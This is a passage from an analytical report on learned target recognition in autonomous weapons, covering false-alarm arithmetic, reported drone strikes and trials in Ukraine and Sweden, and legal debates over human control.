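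American policy partly accounts for this. A Department of Defense testing guidebook (2025) calls for ongoing evaluation as developers refine a model. Under the department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings "substantially differ" from what officials approved. That wording leaves room for argument about retraining. Van Woerden and colleagues used no more than 16 new pictures of each vehicle, which an engineer could call a small change.

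### When half the choices are wrong

A searching weapon can make many mistakes even when its recognition model is accurate. Suppose it flies over 1,000 objects, such as vehicles, sheds and farm machinery, and 10 of them are targets. The model detects 95% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 targets and 9.9 of the 990 other objects, so 51% of the objects it flags are not targets.

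The result surprises people because both rates sound good. But 1% of a large number can easily be more than 95% of a small one. In general,

share of choices that are wrong = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + dp)

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of objects that are targets. The table keeps d at 95% and f at 1%.

| Targets in the area | Targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of choices that are wrong |
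|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 objects | 475 | 5 | 1% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 1 of 1,000 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 91% |
| 10 of 10,000 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 91% |

The top row resembles the columns of Soviet armour that NATO planners expected, against which a fairly crude seeker would be enough. The fourth row is closer to a search for one particular kind of vehicle in a town. In the last row, the weapon looks for the original ten targets in an area with ten times as many objects, so it wrongly flags ten times as many. Longer range and more hours in the air, both selling points for loitering munitions, make such a search possible.

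The worst case is an area the enemy has already left, where every detection is a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after the model has classified 100 objects and over 99% after 500. By then, a weapon that attacks the first object it flags will almost certainly have attacked something that isn't a target.

The calculation treats errors on different objects as independent, which is too simple. A model that mistakes one tractor for a tank will probably make the same mistake with every tractor of that type. It might then produce no false alarms in one village and a dozen in the next, and an average from testing would not predict either number well.

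Raising the threshold reduces the problem. If detection drops to 80% and false alarms to 0.1%, the weapon flags 8 of the 10 targets and about one other object, so 11% of its choices are wrong. To bring that down to 5% while still detecting 95% of targets, the model would have to flag no more than about one in 2,000 of the other objects. Testers could show this at the 95% confidence level by running the model on about 6,000 non-target objects with no false alarms. Such a test is much easier with pictures than with live missiles, which is an advantage of learned vision. But the result would hold only for conditions like those in the pictures. If new terrain cut detection to 60% and raised false alarms to 3%, the weapon would flag 6 targets and almost 30 other objects, and 83% of its choices would be wrong.

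The studies of military vehicles don't report false alarms per object, so their scores can't go directly into the formula. The example shows what to ask a manufacturer: how many objects the model wrongly flags in a place like the one where a crew will use it, and how many targets that place is likely to contain.

Tracking mostly avoids false alarms because a person has already picked the object. A person can also remove many of them by checking each flagged object before the weapon attacks, but only if the operator link works.

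### What older seekers share, and what a camera adds

The same arithmetic applies to any seeker that searches, but the risk of a false match is low for Harpy because very few objects transmit like an air-defence radar. In a district with 1,000 objects, perhaps two or three emit anything close to a listed signature, so there is almost nothing the seeker could mistake for a target. When an anti-radar weapon does pick the wrong target, it is usually another radar, such as the one on the American B-52 in 1991. If a broad library label caused that mistake, it had the same effect as a low threshold. The risk is higher for anti-ship missiles because a container ship can return an echo as strong as a warship's.

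Older seekers also perform worse when the enemy changes its equipment, but the likely result is a missed target. A learned model may also miss an unfamiliar vehicle, or it may label the vehicle as the most similar class it was trained on. Stein and colleagues' detector was prone to this second error because the camouflaged vehicles were mostly easy to detect but hard to classify. If a model confused civilian vehicles with military ones, the weapon could attack a civilian vehicle.

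A picture contains a great deal that a radar signal doesn't. With a camera, a model could detect a bus queue beside the target, and engineers could program the weapon to break off the attack. FLIR says its software can already wave off an attack when conditions change. The models that Liezenga and colleagues tested did best with people who appeared large in the picture, the only task on which any of them scored above 60. They did worst with small objects seen from the air, and people on the ground look small until late in a dive. A weapon that relied on such a model might detect the queue only moments before impact.

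Some of this advantage comes from the camera, since Harop's operator can notice the queue without a learned model. Learned recognition makes a difference when the link fails, because the weapon can still make some use of the picture. Learned recognition may then be better than a radar receiver at avoiding a civilian object, provided its training covered that kind of object in that kind of place.

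A camera may be no better than a radar receiver at showing who owns the target. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, for example, so a model could correctly identify a tank as a T-72 and still send the weapon into a friendly one.

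## What have weapons with learned target recognition done in combat and trials?

Armies have mostly used learned target recognition to follow a target that a person has already picked. Public reports also describe a few attacks, nearly all in the war in Ukraine, in which the weapon apparently picked its own target. The best documented of these killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The evidence for the others is weaker, and in one case it comes almost entirely from what a drone maker told a magazine.

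### Last-stage guidance in Ukraine

Both armies fly large numbers of small attack drones that a pilot steers by video. The signal is most likely to fail near the end of the flight, when the drone sinks behind trees or buildings and comes within reach of jammers near the target. With last-stage guidance, the pilot finds and marks a target on the video, and software on the drone steers the rest of the way, even if the signal fails. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) calls this stage the "last mile".

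This resembles lock-on before launch, except that the lock happens in flight. A Javelin gunner locks the seeker onto one vehicle and then fires. A drone pilot launches first, searches for a target, and locks the seeker onto it from perhaps a few hundred metres away. In both cases a person picks one object, and the weapon needs no operator link afterwards. The drone also flies without a link only briefly. At 90 kilometres per hour, a drone that loses its signal 500 metres from the target arrives 20 seconds later. The pilot may have had a better view than the gunner, since the camera was closer. But the drone needs a working link until the pilot has found and marked a target, while Javelin never needs one.

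Auterion, a drone software company, says it will supply Ukraine with 50,000 modules that steer a drone to a target the operator has selected, according to Army Recognition's *Auterion's AI swarm drone strike test signals the future battlefield*. Dozens of Ukrainian units use an AI drone from The Fourth Law, a local firm, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). NPR calls that drone autonomous, but journalists use the word for anything from holding a lock on a target to choosing one. Some last-stage guidance may rely on a cheap contrast tracker with no learned model.

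Footage published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition lock on to an armoured vehicle, then swerve into a pile of debris at the last moment, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. One clip can't show how often this happens. The institute also found that both sides had trouble getting machine learning to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and put their effort into fibre-optic drones instead. The pilot controls these through a thin cable that radio jammers can't affect, and can choose the target and call off the attack until impact unless the cable breaks or runs out.

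Automating the last stage also lets one person attack more targets. On 13 January 2026, at a military range in Florida, a single operator used Auterion's system to hit three targets with three drones at the same time, according to a company press release quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*.

Ukraine has automated more of the process when the target is another drone. One system for intercepting Russia's Shahed attack drones automates 95% of the interception and has worked in combat, according to *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026). A person may still approve each interception, since that step could fall within the other 5%.

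### The test near Bakhmut

The public account of this test comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. He described it to New Scientist, which published the story on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's notice of the article, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Kokhanovskyy said that in 2024 a group of ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in a setting called "Terminator mode". People chose the area and when to launch, and the drones then searched the area and attacked what they found.

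By this account there was no operator link and no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Piloted drones later inspected the area, and people reviewing the results counted "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

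That later flight is the only reported check on the story, and it is a weak one. A camera can show that a truck was destroyed, but not whether software or a pilot chose it, or whether artillery had already killed the soldiers. It is also unclear what happened to all ten drones, so the test can't be used to estimate how often they missed or attacked something worthless.

Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy thinks the rules should change and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a person only for the last step, Small Wars Journal reported in June. He therefore has a commercial reason to tell the story, but it would be odd to invent a test that seems to conflict with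 his own government's policy. The test probably took place in some form, but his account is the only evidence of what the drones chose.

If the account is accurate, the software only had to find people and vehicles, because whoever picked the area had already decided to treat everything in it as an enemy. That decision could be defensible only where civilians have left, as they may have left the fields around nearby Chasiv Yar because the town was so heavily contested. Even there, it ignores the law against attacking soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

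### Russia's V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, HUR, wrote on 9 June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone can use AI to search for and select targets. The V2U is a propeller-driven loitering munition with a 2.9-kilogram warhead. Russia first used it in combat in February 2025, in the Sumy region, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The physical evidence for the HUR claim is parts from recovered drones, mainly a good camera and a small commercial computer from the American company Nvidia that can run a recognition model.

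With these parts, a V2U could find and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if its developers have trained the models well, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. The same camera and computer are also used for navigation. HUR thinks that the drone compares the ground below with stored images. According to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* (GUR is another spelling of HUR), HUR found only one satellite-navigation module and took this as a sign that Russia had given up on satellite signals because of Ukrainian jamming.

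Some later accounts go further, such as Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*, which describes V2Us searching for objects that match preloaded images of tanks, rocket launchers and air defences. HUR described stored images used for navigation, so the article may have confused navigation with target recognition.

V2U also has an operator link. Recovered drones contained a mobile-network router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider, and the router lets a pilot fly the drone by video. Crediting the software with the choice of target in a particular strike therefore requires knowing whether the link was in use.

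The most detailed report of an attack comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us. He said that seven of them struck the village of Velykyi Burluk, in the Kharkiv region, in May 2025. By his account, the drones apparently detected a cluster of vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and then dived. Long War Journal suggests that, if the targets were civilian and the drones did choose them, the software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers may have meant it to attack both, since soldiers on each side often drive civilian vehicles. A Russian pilot could also have picked the vehicles over the mobile link. Beskrestnov inferred from how the drones behaved that they chose their own targets, but an attack directed by a pilot might have looked much the same from the ground.

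Beskrestnov estimated in mid-May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2Us a day, so it matters whether software or pilots chose their targets. If software chose the target on even one flight in ten, that would be three to five such attacks a day, far more than the single test near Bakhmut. If pilots chose every target, the V2U belongs in the category of last-stage guidance.

There is better evidence that some Russian developers want software to make the choice. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted a Russian group using its Claude model to try to develop a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026).

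### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer linked the deaths to AI targeting in The New York Times on 24 August. Later accounts such as Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) rely on his report, so they do not independently confirm the link.

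According to the Ukrainian officers and drone experts Kramer interviewed, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once it was close, its software chose the object to hit, most likely a propane tank, which its developers had trained it to recognise.

This case has the strongest physical evidence. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times report, the drones had cameras but no antennas. The fatal one was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Ukrainian officials also said that the onboard computer was not encrypted, so examiners could view its terrain images and read code showing which kinds of target the drone would attack. Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the computers were its product.

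The Nvidia module and the lack of an antenna don't prove that the drone chose its own target. The module could be there for navigation alone, and a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code would be better proof, because it bears directly on how the drone chose a target, but outsiders depend on Ukrainian officials for it, and they represent one side in the war. Meduza also points out that the Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The reporters examined two other drones.

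The operators selected one petrol station, which left the drone's software only a few tanks and pumps to choose from. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that the operators selected a category of target rather than a victim. But a government could argue that the tanks at one station are a "specific group of targets", in which case paragraph 25 of the UN experts' report would not cover the attack.

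The Insider reported that the drone failed to get around a building near the station, so the software did not cause the deaths by mistaking something else for a propane tank. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. People had already put civilians in danger by sending an explosive to a petrol station in a city. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at such stations and at military recruitment centres, but they did not know why.

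Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says Ukraine is running its own tests in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza found no reports of deaths from the Crimean tests.

### The Swedish trial

The trial in Sweden took place in January 2026 but drew wide attention only that September. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar report, describes the flight. People set the mission and its limits, one of them pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by without intervening. The drone was an ALMA from the arms maker BAE Systems, with software from the Swedish startup Scaleout. It detected several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive.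 Amir's original TechRadar report, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), notes in its headline that the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

Reports disagree about whether the drone had a communications link during the trial. The headline of *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) refers to "zero external comms", while InternetUA describes a continuous connection throughout the exercise. They could both be partly right if the software needed no signal to find and attack the vehicle, but the team kept a link open so that the pilot could step in.

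The term "NATO-backed" is also imprecise. NATO's accelerator for defence startups, DIANA, selected Scaleout as one of its companies in 2025, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*, but that doesn't mean NATO ran the trial or approved a weapon.

Scaleout, the developer, posted *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) in February, seven months before the headlines. The paper describes a test at Karlskoga in which a drone detected, ranked and pursued vehicles with no operator involved in the pursuit. However, it names a different aircraft and lists a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle as the target types. Scaleout may have flown more than one aircraft that week. The paper calls the event a strike demonstration but does not describe the drone releasing a weapon. According to InternetUA, BAE's press release about the event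 did not mention the strike, so the claim that the drone hit anything probably comes from Scaleout.

Scaleout's post also reads like marketing in places. It describes the mission as "deep in the Swedish arctic", although Karlskoga is about 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle. Scaleout reports that heavy fog challenged the detection models, but doesn't give the number of flights or wrong choices.

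People had set the criteria for ranking targets before the flight, so the drone chose its target much as a Harpy does when working through a priority list of radars. Unlike the Harpy, the Swedish drone had to recognise its targets in camera images, which introduces errors.

### How far jamming has moved the choice of target

Jamming has clearly helped to shift control of the last seconds of many attacks from the pilot to the drone. It is harder to show that jamming has also shifted the choice of target. No one has reported, in any of the four cases, that a jammer cut the link and the weapon then chose something to attack.

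| Case | What people had fixed | What the weapon reportedly chose | Operator link | Evidence that the weapon chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhmut, 2024 | An area | Everything it attacked | None, by design | The developer's account |
| V2U, since 2025 | Unclear, perhaps an area and types of target | Possibly individual vehicles | Available, but its use in each strike is unknown | Inference from parts and behaviour |
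| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | One petrol station | One object there, probably a propane tank | None, judging by the missing antennas | Wreckage and code, as Ukrainian officials describe them |
| Sweden, 2026 | A mapped area and ranking criteria | One vehicle | Open throughout, by one account | Probably the developer's account |

Engineers may still have designed these weapons to work without a link because they expected jamming to break it. But there are other reasons for the same design, much like those that led to the Bat in 1945. Kramer writes that drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, and a drone that flies itself keeps them out of danger. A drone that transmits nothing also gives defenders no signal to detect.

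Euromaidan Press reports that V2U can reach up to 60 kilometres behind the front line. At that range, a low-flying drone can drop below the horizon and lose its direct link to the operator even without jamming. A relay or the enemy's mobile network can restore the link, but an army might not want to depend on either.

The effect of jamming probably depends most on the kind of target. People can choose a fixed target, such as a petrol station, before launch, so losing the link prevents only the final correction. They can't choose a truck that may have moved until the drone arrives. If the link has gone by then, the army can give up on such targets or let software choose them. For targets within reach of a fibre-optic cable, it can control the drone through the cable instead, as both sides have often done. Jamming therefore gives armies the most reason to let software choose when the target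 is mobile and too far away for a cable.

So far, armies seem to have let software choose targets mainly in tests. Meduza reports that they have used machine vision at scale only for the final stage of an attack, after an operator has picked the target. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to NPR.

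The V2U could change this conclusion. If its software was already choosing targets in 2025, Russia made that shift on a large scale and nobody outside the country has been able to confirm it. Small Wars Journal notes that drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators may have only the wreckage to examine.

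## Does the case for the older weapons extend to learned target recognition?

The case for the older weapons extends to a learned tracker that follows an object a person picked, provided the tracker stops when it loses that object. It may extend to a learned seeker that searches open sea for one class of warship, if the maker has the right test results. It doesn't extend to a learned seeker that searches inhabited land for vehicles or people, because most of the old reasons fail there. The one that still holds is that people keep their legal duties, which is true for every weapon.

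Some invented details make the three cases easier to compare. The tracker is on a small drone. When the drone is 500 metres from a lorry, an operator marks the lorry on the video, the link fails, and software steers for the last 20 seconds. In the sea search, planners send a loitering weapon to spend an hour searching 2,000 square nautical miles of open water for one class of enemy frigate. In the land search, a similar weapon spends an afternoon over a district of farms and villages, looking for military vehicles or soldiers.

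| Ground for acceptance | Tracker | Sea search | Land search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person chose the specific target | Yes, unless the tracker switches objects | No | No |
| The target class is narrow and military by nature | The operator judges the object directly | Yes, if the model recognises the class reliably | Only for armoured vehicles |
| Time and area are limited | Seconds, one object | Yes, if planners know what ships are there | Only on paper, unless civilians have left |
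| Behaviour is predictable from testing | Largely | Possibly | No, on present evidence |
| Legal duties stay with people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A person chose the target

Aurel Sari, a law professor at Exeter, divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Attackers have to gather information about an object, assess how reliable it is, decide whether the law lets them attack such an object, and confirm that the object they are about to hit is the one they assessed, which he calls individuation. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't help if the seeker is pointed at a civilian van.

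The operator who marks the lorry can finish all four tasks before the link fails. After that, it hardly matters whether the software follows a patch of contrast or a learned appearance, as long as it follows the same lorry. The maker should therefore have to show how often the software fails to do so. If smoke or trees hide the lorry in one attack out of five, and the tracker picks up a different vehicle in one in ten of those cases, the weapon would attack a vehicle nobody chose in 2% of attacks. Testers can measure how often the tracker switches vehicles fairly cheaply by filming marked vehicles in traffic.

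The maker should also have to show what the drone does when it can't find the lorry again. If it starts looking for another lorry instead of breaking off, it has become a search weapon rather than a tracker, and on some products one software setting determines which it does. The adopted wording of paragraph 25, the UN expert group's description of autonomous weapons, covers any system that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without an operator's intervention. A drone with a dormant search mode probably fits that description, even though the paragraph excludes attacks on targets that people picked. This seems right for a legal weapons review, because reviewers should examine the search mode even if crews have orders not to use it. Sari worries in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that "capable of" could extend much further, to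 any sensor in a network that might feed data to such a weapon.

In the sea and land searches no person picks the object, which was already true of Harpy. Learned recognition changes how much the weapon has to work out. Sari compares Harpy with the SPICE-250, a glide bomb from the Israeli company Rafael. In one mode, the SPICE-250 learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and matches them to its camera's view. With both weapons, people decide in advance which kinds of object may be attacked, and the weapon confirms the individual object. But Harpy only has to match a signal to a list, while the SPICE-250 relies on visible features as proxies for legally relevant facts. Sari concludes that the machine's share of the work is larger with the SPICE-250.

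### A class that is military by nature

Harpy was easier to accept because air-defence radars are military by nature and transmit signals that almost nothing else transmits. Discussions of Harpy tend to treat these two properties as one, but the difference matters for a learned seeker. A frigate or a tank is as military as any radar, but the model has to infer what it is from its appearance rather than from a distinctive signal.

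At sea that inference may be good enough, because there are few other ships to mistake for the target. With one other ship per 200 square nautical miles, the search area holds ten ships besides the frigate. If the model detects 95% of frigates and wrongly flags 1% of other ships, about one in ten of the ships it flags is the wrong one. On land, where 10 of 1,000 objects were targets, the same rates made half of the weapon's choices wrong. If the target has left, the chance of flagging at least one of the ten remaining ships is about 10%, while a false alarm among 1,000 objects on land is practically certain.

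One wrong ship in ten is still far too many. To cut that to 1%, the model could flag no more than about one innocent ship in 1,000. Even a perfect model would leave planners with some problems, because navies sell frigates abroad, so a neutral country may sail the same class, and a frigate that has surrendered looks much like one that hasn't.

On land, an armoured vehicle is military by nature, so a weapon that searches for armour at least starts with a class of military objects. A pickup truck carrying ammunition is a military objective only while someone uses it that way. Training a model on pictures of pickups, however many, will not teach it to tell what a covered truck is carrying. The maker would have to show that the model can recognise the use as well as the vehicle, and can tell when the use has stopped.

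The case is harder still to make for weapons that target people. The ICRC's August 2026 working paper says it is difficult to envisage realistic combat in which such autonomous weapons would not create a significant risk of breaking the law, because wounded, sick and surrendering fighters are protected as well as civilians. An ICRC position paper adds that a person's status can change rapidly just before a strike. A soldier can drop a rifle in the seconds a drone needs to dive. Someone defending such a weapon would need evidence that its model recognises surrender and injury from the air, in poor light, among people who may be trying to hide. The published tests of detectors on military footage measure only whether the model can find a person.

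*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper from the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, demands a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, whatever such tests might show. The campaign considers this an ethical issue as well as a legal one, so a better detection score would not resolve its objection.

### Minutes, miles and the number of attacks

*Target profiles* (Moyes, 2020) describes these weapons as a process that runs from sensor data through analysis to force, inside an "envelope" of time and space where no human is engaged. The tracker's envelope lasts 20 seconds and contains a stretch of road. For the searches, the important question is how well planners know what is inside the envelope.

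The number of objects in the search area also matters for a learned seeker, though it hardly did for Harpy. A camera with a learned model could mistake any of another thousand tractors for a target, but they don't make a radar receiver more likely to err, because tractors don't transmit. The case for letting a weapon search farmland for nine hours is therefore weaker for a learned seeker than for Harpy, where it was already doubtful.

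In the sea search, planners can predict fairly well which ships the weapon might encounter. Most large merchant ships broadcast their identity and position, so planners can count them before launch. They can also work out which others might enter the area, since a ship making 15 knots covers only 15 nautical miles in the hour. But some ships switch off their transmitters, especially in wartime, and fishing boats may not carry one. Planners would have to watch the area from the air or accept that their count is too low.

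For the land search, planners would need to know that civilians have left and will stay away. They may be able to know this about a strip of ruined fields between two armies, as perhaps near Bakhmut in 2024. They can't know it about a district where people still live, even for an afternoon. They could confine the search to one military compound, but then they would no longer be searching inhabited land.

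The number of attacks was hardly an issue with the older weapons, since a Harpy destroys itself in its only attack. A drone that drops munitions can attack several times, and an army can launch many drones with the same model. In the earlier example with the stricter threshold, 11% of the weapon's choices were wrong. Twenty such drones making one strike each would make about two wrong strikes on average. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one would be 90%. But twenty copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, so the wrong strikes could all fall in one district. With a limit of one or two attacks, followed by a pause to look at the results, people would catch a shared mistake early.

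### What testing can show

Opponents' most important point about these weapons concerns testing, and they tend to overstate it. According to an advocacy paper from the ICRC (2026), adding AI, "particularly non-deterministic AI", exponentially increases unpredictability. No measurement supports the word "exponentially". Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that machine learning systems adapt in real time and exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee, so nobody can fully predict or explain their choices in advance. He believes the law requires both. But a seeker whose model stays fixed after training doesn't adapt in real time, and the treaty article he cites requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, which is less than fully explaining every choice.

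A narrower version of the argument survives these objections. Even with a fixed model, nobody can list the images on which it will fail, and good results in familiar places have not reliably predicted results in unfamiliar ones. How much this matters depends on how varied the weapon's surroundings are.

Conditions vary a lot for the tracker, but its job is easy and short, and a person saw the object moments earlier. At sea, the background is mostly water and the number of ship types is limited. Testers could show with 95% confidence that a recognition model's false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000 by running it on about 3,000 different merchant ships without a false alarm. They would have to repeat the test for fog, rough water, night and unusual angles, and for ships that an enemy has repainted or disguised. This would take a lot of work, but a navy could do it before a war, and any outside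 expert could check the method.

The land search would need the same evidence for each district, season and mix of civilian traffic. A model that recognised 96% of vehicles in radar images of familiar scenes got only about 20% right in new ones, and traffic during a war doesn't look like traffic before it. An army could collect test images of its own territory in advance, but it would have more trouble doing so for a town it hasn't reached, which is where it would want a weapon that needs no link.

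The UN expert group's June 2026 draft called for the functions that choose and attack targets to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In his Lieber Institute article, Sari interprets this to mean that people may hand a verification task to a machine only if the operator can anticipate how the machine will perform it and can account afterwards for how it did. A well-tested sea search might meet this standard, at least if the weapon transmits its last picture before it hits, but the land search would not.

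### Who decides, and when

The debate is about when people must carry out their legal duties. Nobody in it thinks a machine can have such duties. According to Sari, the ICRC treats the moment of activation as the start of each attack. On this view, whoever launches the weapon must be satisfied then that every strike it could make, anywhere in the area and at any time during the flight, will be lawful, and can't delegate that judgement to a machine.

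Sari objects that at launch there is no specific object to verify. He adds that the ICRC also wants attackers to keep gathering information during an attack, which only the weapon can do if it selects its own targets. He argues that if people had to make every legal determination before launch, nobody could ever lawfully use such a weapon. However, an ICRC official told reporters that the organization was not calling for a ban on all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026).

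He gives designers three options. The weapon can return control to a person before it attacks, which slows it down and requires a link. It can make the legal assessment itself, but most experts agree that present systems can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it can break off whenever an attack would require a judgement it can't make, which includes any attack that might damage a civilian object.

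The disagreement makes less difference in these three cases than one might expect. At sea, planners who know that every frigate of that class in the area belongs to the enemy can come close to doing what the ICRC asks. A weapon built to Sari's last option would break off its attack if a merchant ship was alongside the target, but this would rarely happen. Over inhabited land, planners can't vouch for every possible strike. A weapon that broke off whenever it might damage a house or a parked car would hardly ever attack, so it would be of little use to an army.

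Castellanos-Jankiewicz raises the separate problem of what happens after a mistake. He asks who intended the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators had not selected a victim. International criminal law generally requires intent. He thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching.

Much of this also applies to Harpy, and a state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack without anyone having intended it. But a learned seeker makes the investigation harder. After a mistaken Harpy strike, someone with the signature list could see which entry matched the radar. Investigating a learned seeker's mistake would require both the model and the picture it acted on, and a drone without a link usually destroys that picture along with itself. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also complains that the UN expert group's report gives no responsibility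 to the companies that build these systems. That complaint is stronger for learned seekers, because the developers' choice of training pictures helps determine what counts as a target, which used to be set by a military's signature list.

### The case for continuity

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in their October 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, treat autonomy as the amount of discretion a weapon has in selecting and attacking targets, which militaries have been increasing for a long time. Their earliest example is a light-chasing "electric dog" that the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. built in 1916 to show how boats and torpedoes might guide themselves. Later examples include the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which combined optics, a computer and an autopilot, the guided bombs of the Vietnam War, and the air-defence guns and missiles of the 1980s. They see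 AI as one more way of providing autonomy. In their view, the models that run on a weapon should have narrow, well-bounded jobs, and it isn't yet clear what a large language model would add.

The law partly supports this view. In December 2025 the UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally agreed on a draft affirming that humanitarian law governs all weapons, past, present and future, whatever their technology. If a learned seeker and a radar seeker would cause the same civilian harm for the same military gain, it is hard to see why the law should treat them differently.

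Russia takes this furthest. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By then Russia had reportedly been testing self-targeting drones on a Ukrainian city for several months, so it had an obvious interest in letting states choose their own forms of control. Türkiye took a milder position, telling the expert group that the report's references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law, according to the UN transcript of 4 September.

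The most persuasive part of the case is that learned vision could spare civilians whom a radar receiver can't detect. In the earlier example, a radar stood beside a market that was open for two of the nine hours of a Harpy's flight, so a strike had a 2 in 9 chance of falling in market hours. If the Harpy also carried a camera and a model that recognised the crowd and broke off the attack four times out of five, the chance of a strike in market hours would fall to about 1 in 22. Someone who accepts the ordinary Harpy has little reason to object to this version just because its recognition is learned.

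In that example, however, the learned model can only veto attacks that the radar seeker would otherwise have made. If it mistakes hay bales for a crowd, the radar survives. The weapon might then find a worse target, but that target would still need to emit a matching radar signal. When the model selects the target, the same kind of mistake starts an attack. The humanitarian argument is therefore strong for adding a learned model to a weapon whose targets are already narrow, but much weaker for using the model to search a village.

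Horowitz and Kahn's history has a similar limit. People had identified the bridges that the Vietnam-era bombs hit and picked the targets that bomber crews aimed at with the Norden sight. The air-defence systems fire at incoming missiles and aircraft, and even in that role Patriot has shot down friendly jets. These precedents support the case for the tracker well and the case for the sea search to a degree, but none involves searching for pickups or people among civilians. Horowitz and Kahn may not mean the precedents to justify such searches, since they also call proof that a weapon works a precondition for using it.

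### The case against, and some replies

Opponents can accept that autonomy is a matter of degree and still want a limit on it. Governments often set limits on continuous scales. To qualify for one exemption in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, for example, a weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms, and meet several other conditions. Neither number is a natural threshold. States chose numbers that excluded the weapons they were worried about from the exemption.

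They can also accept that a weapon's legality depends on its effects. Commanders have to judge those effects in advance, and the technique determines how well they can. Recognizing a broad class such as "military vehicle" depends on context that may not be in the image, and commanders have no list of the ways the model can fail. On this view, learned recognition fails the ordinary test that users must be able to anticipate and limit what a weapon does.

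A defender of learned target recognition might answer that nobody can list the ways a tired 19-year-old gunner will fail either, and the law still lets armies use gunners. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect prediction, but it is less convincing for large numbers of weapons. A gunner's mistake usually stays with that gunner, while an army may copy a model's mistake to every drone it owns. An officer can also ask a gunner afterwards what happened.

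The opponents' strongest argument is against treating Harpy as a precedent. Harpy has no confirmed strike to learn from, and governments never decided that nine hours without an operator link was acceptable. The ICRC points to anti-personnel landmines, for which states first tried restrictions and precautionary measures and later moved to a full ban.

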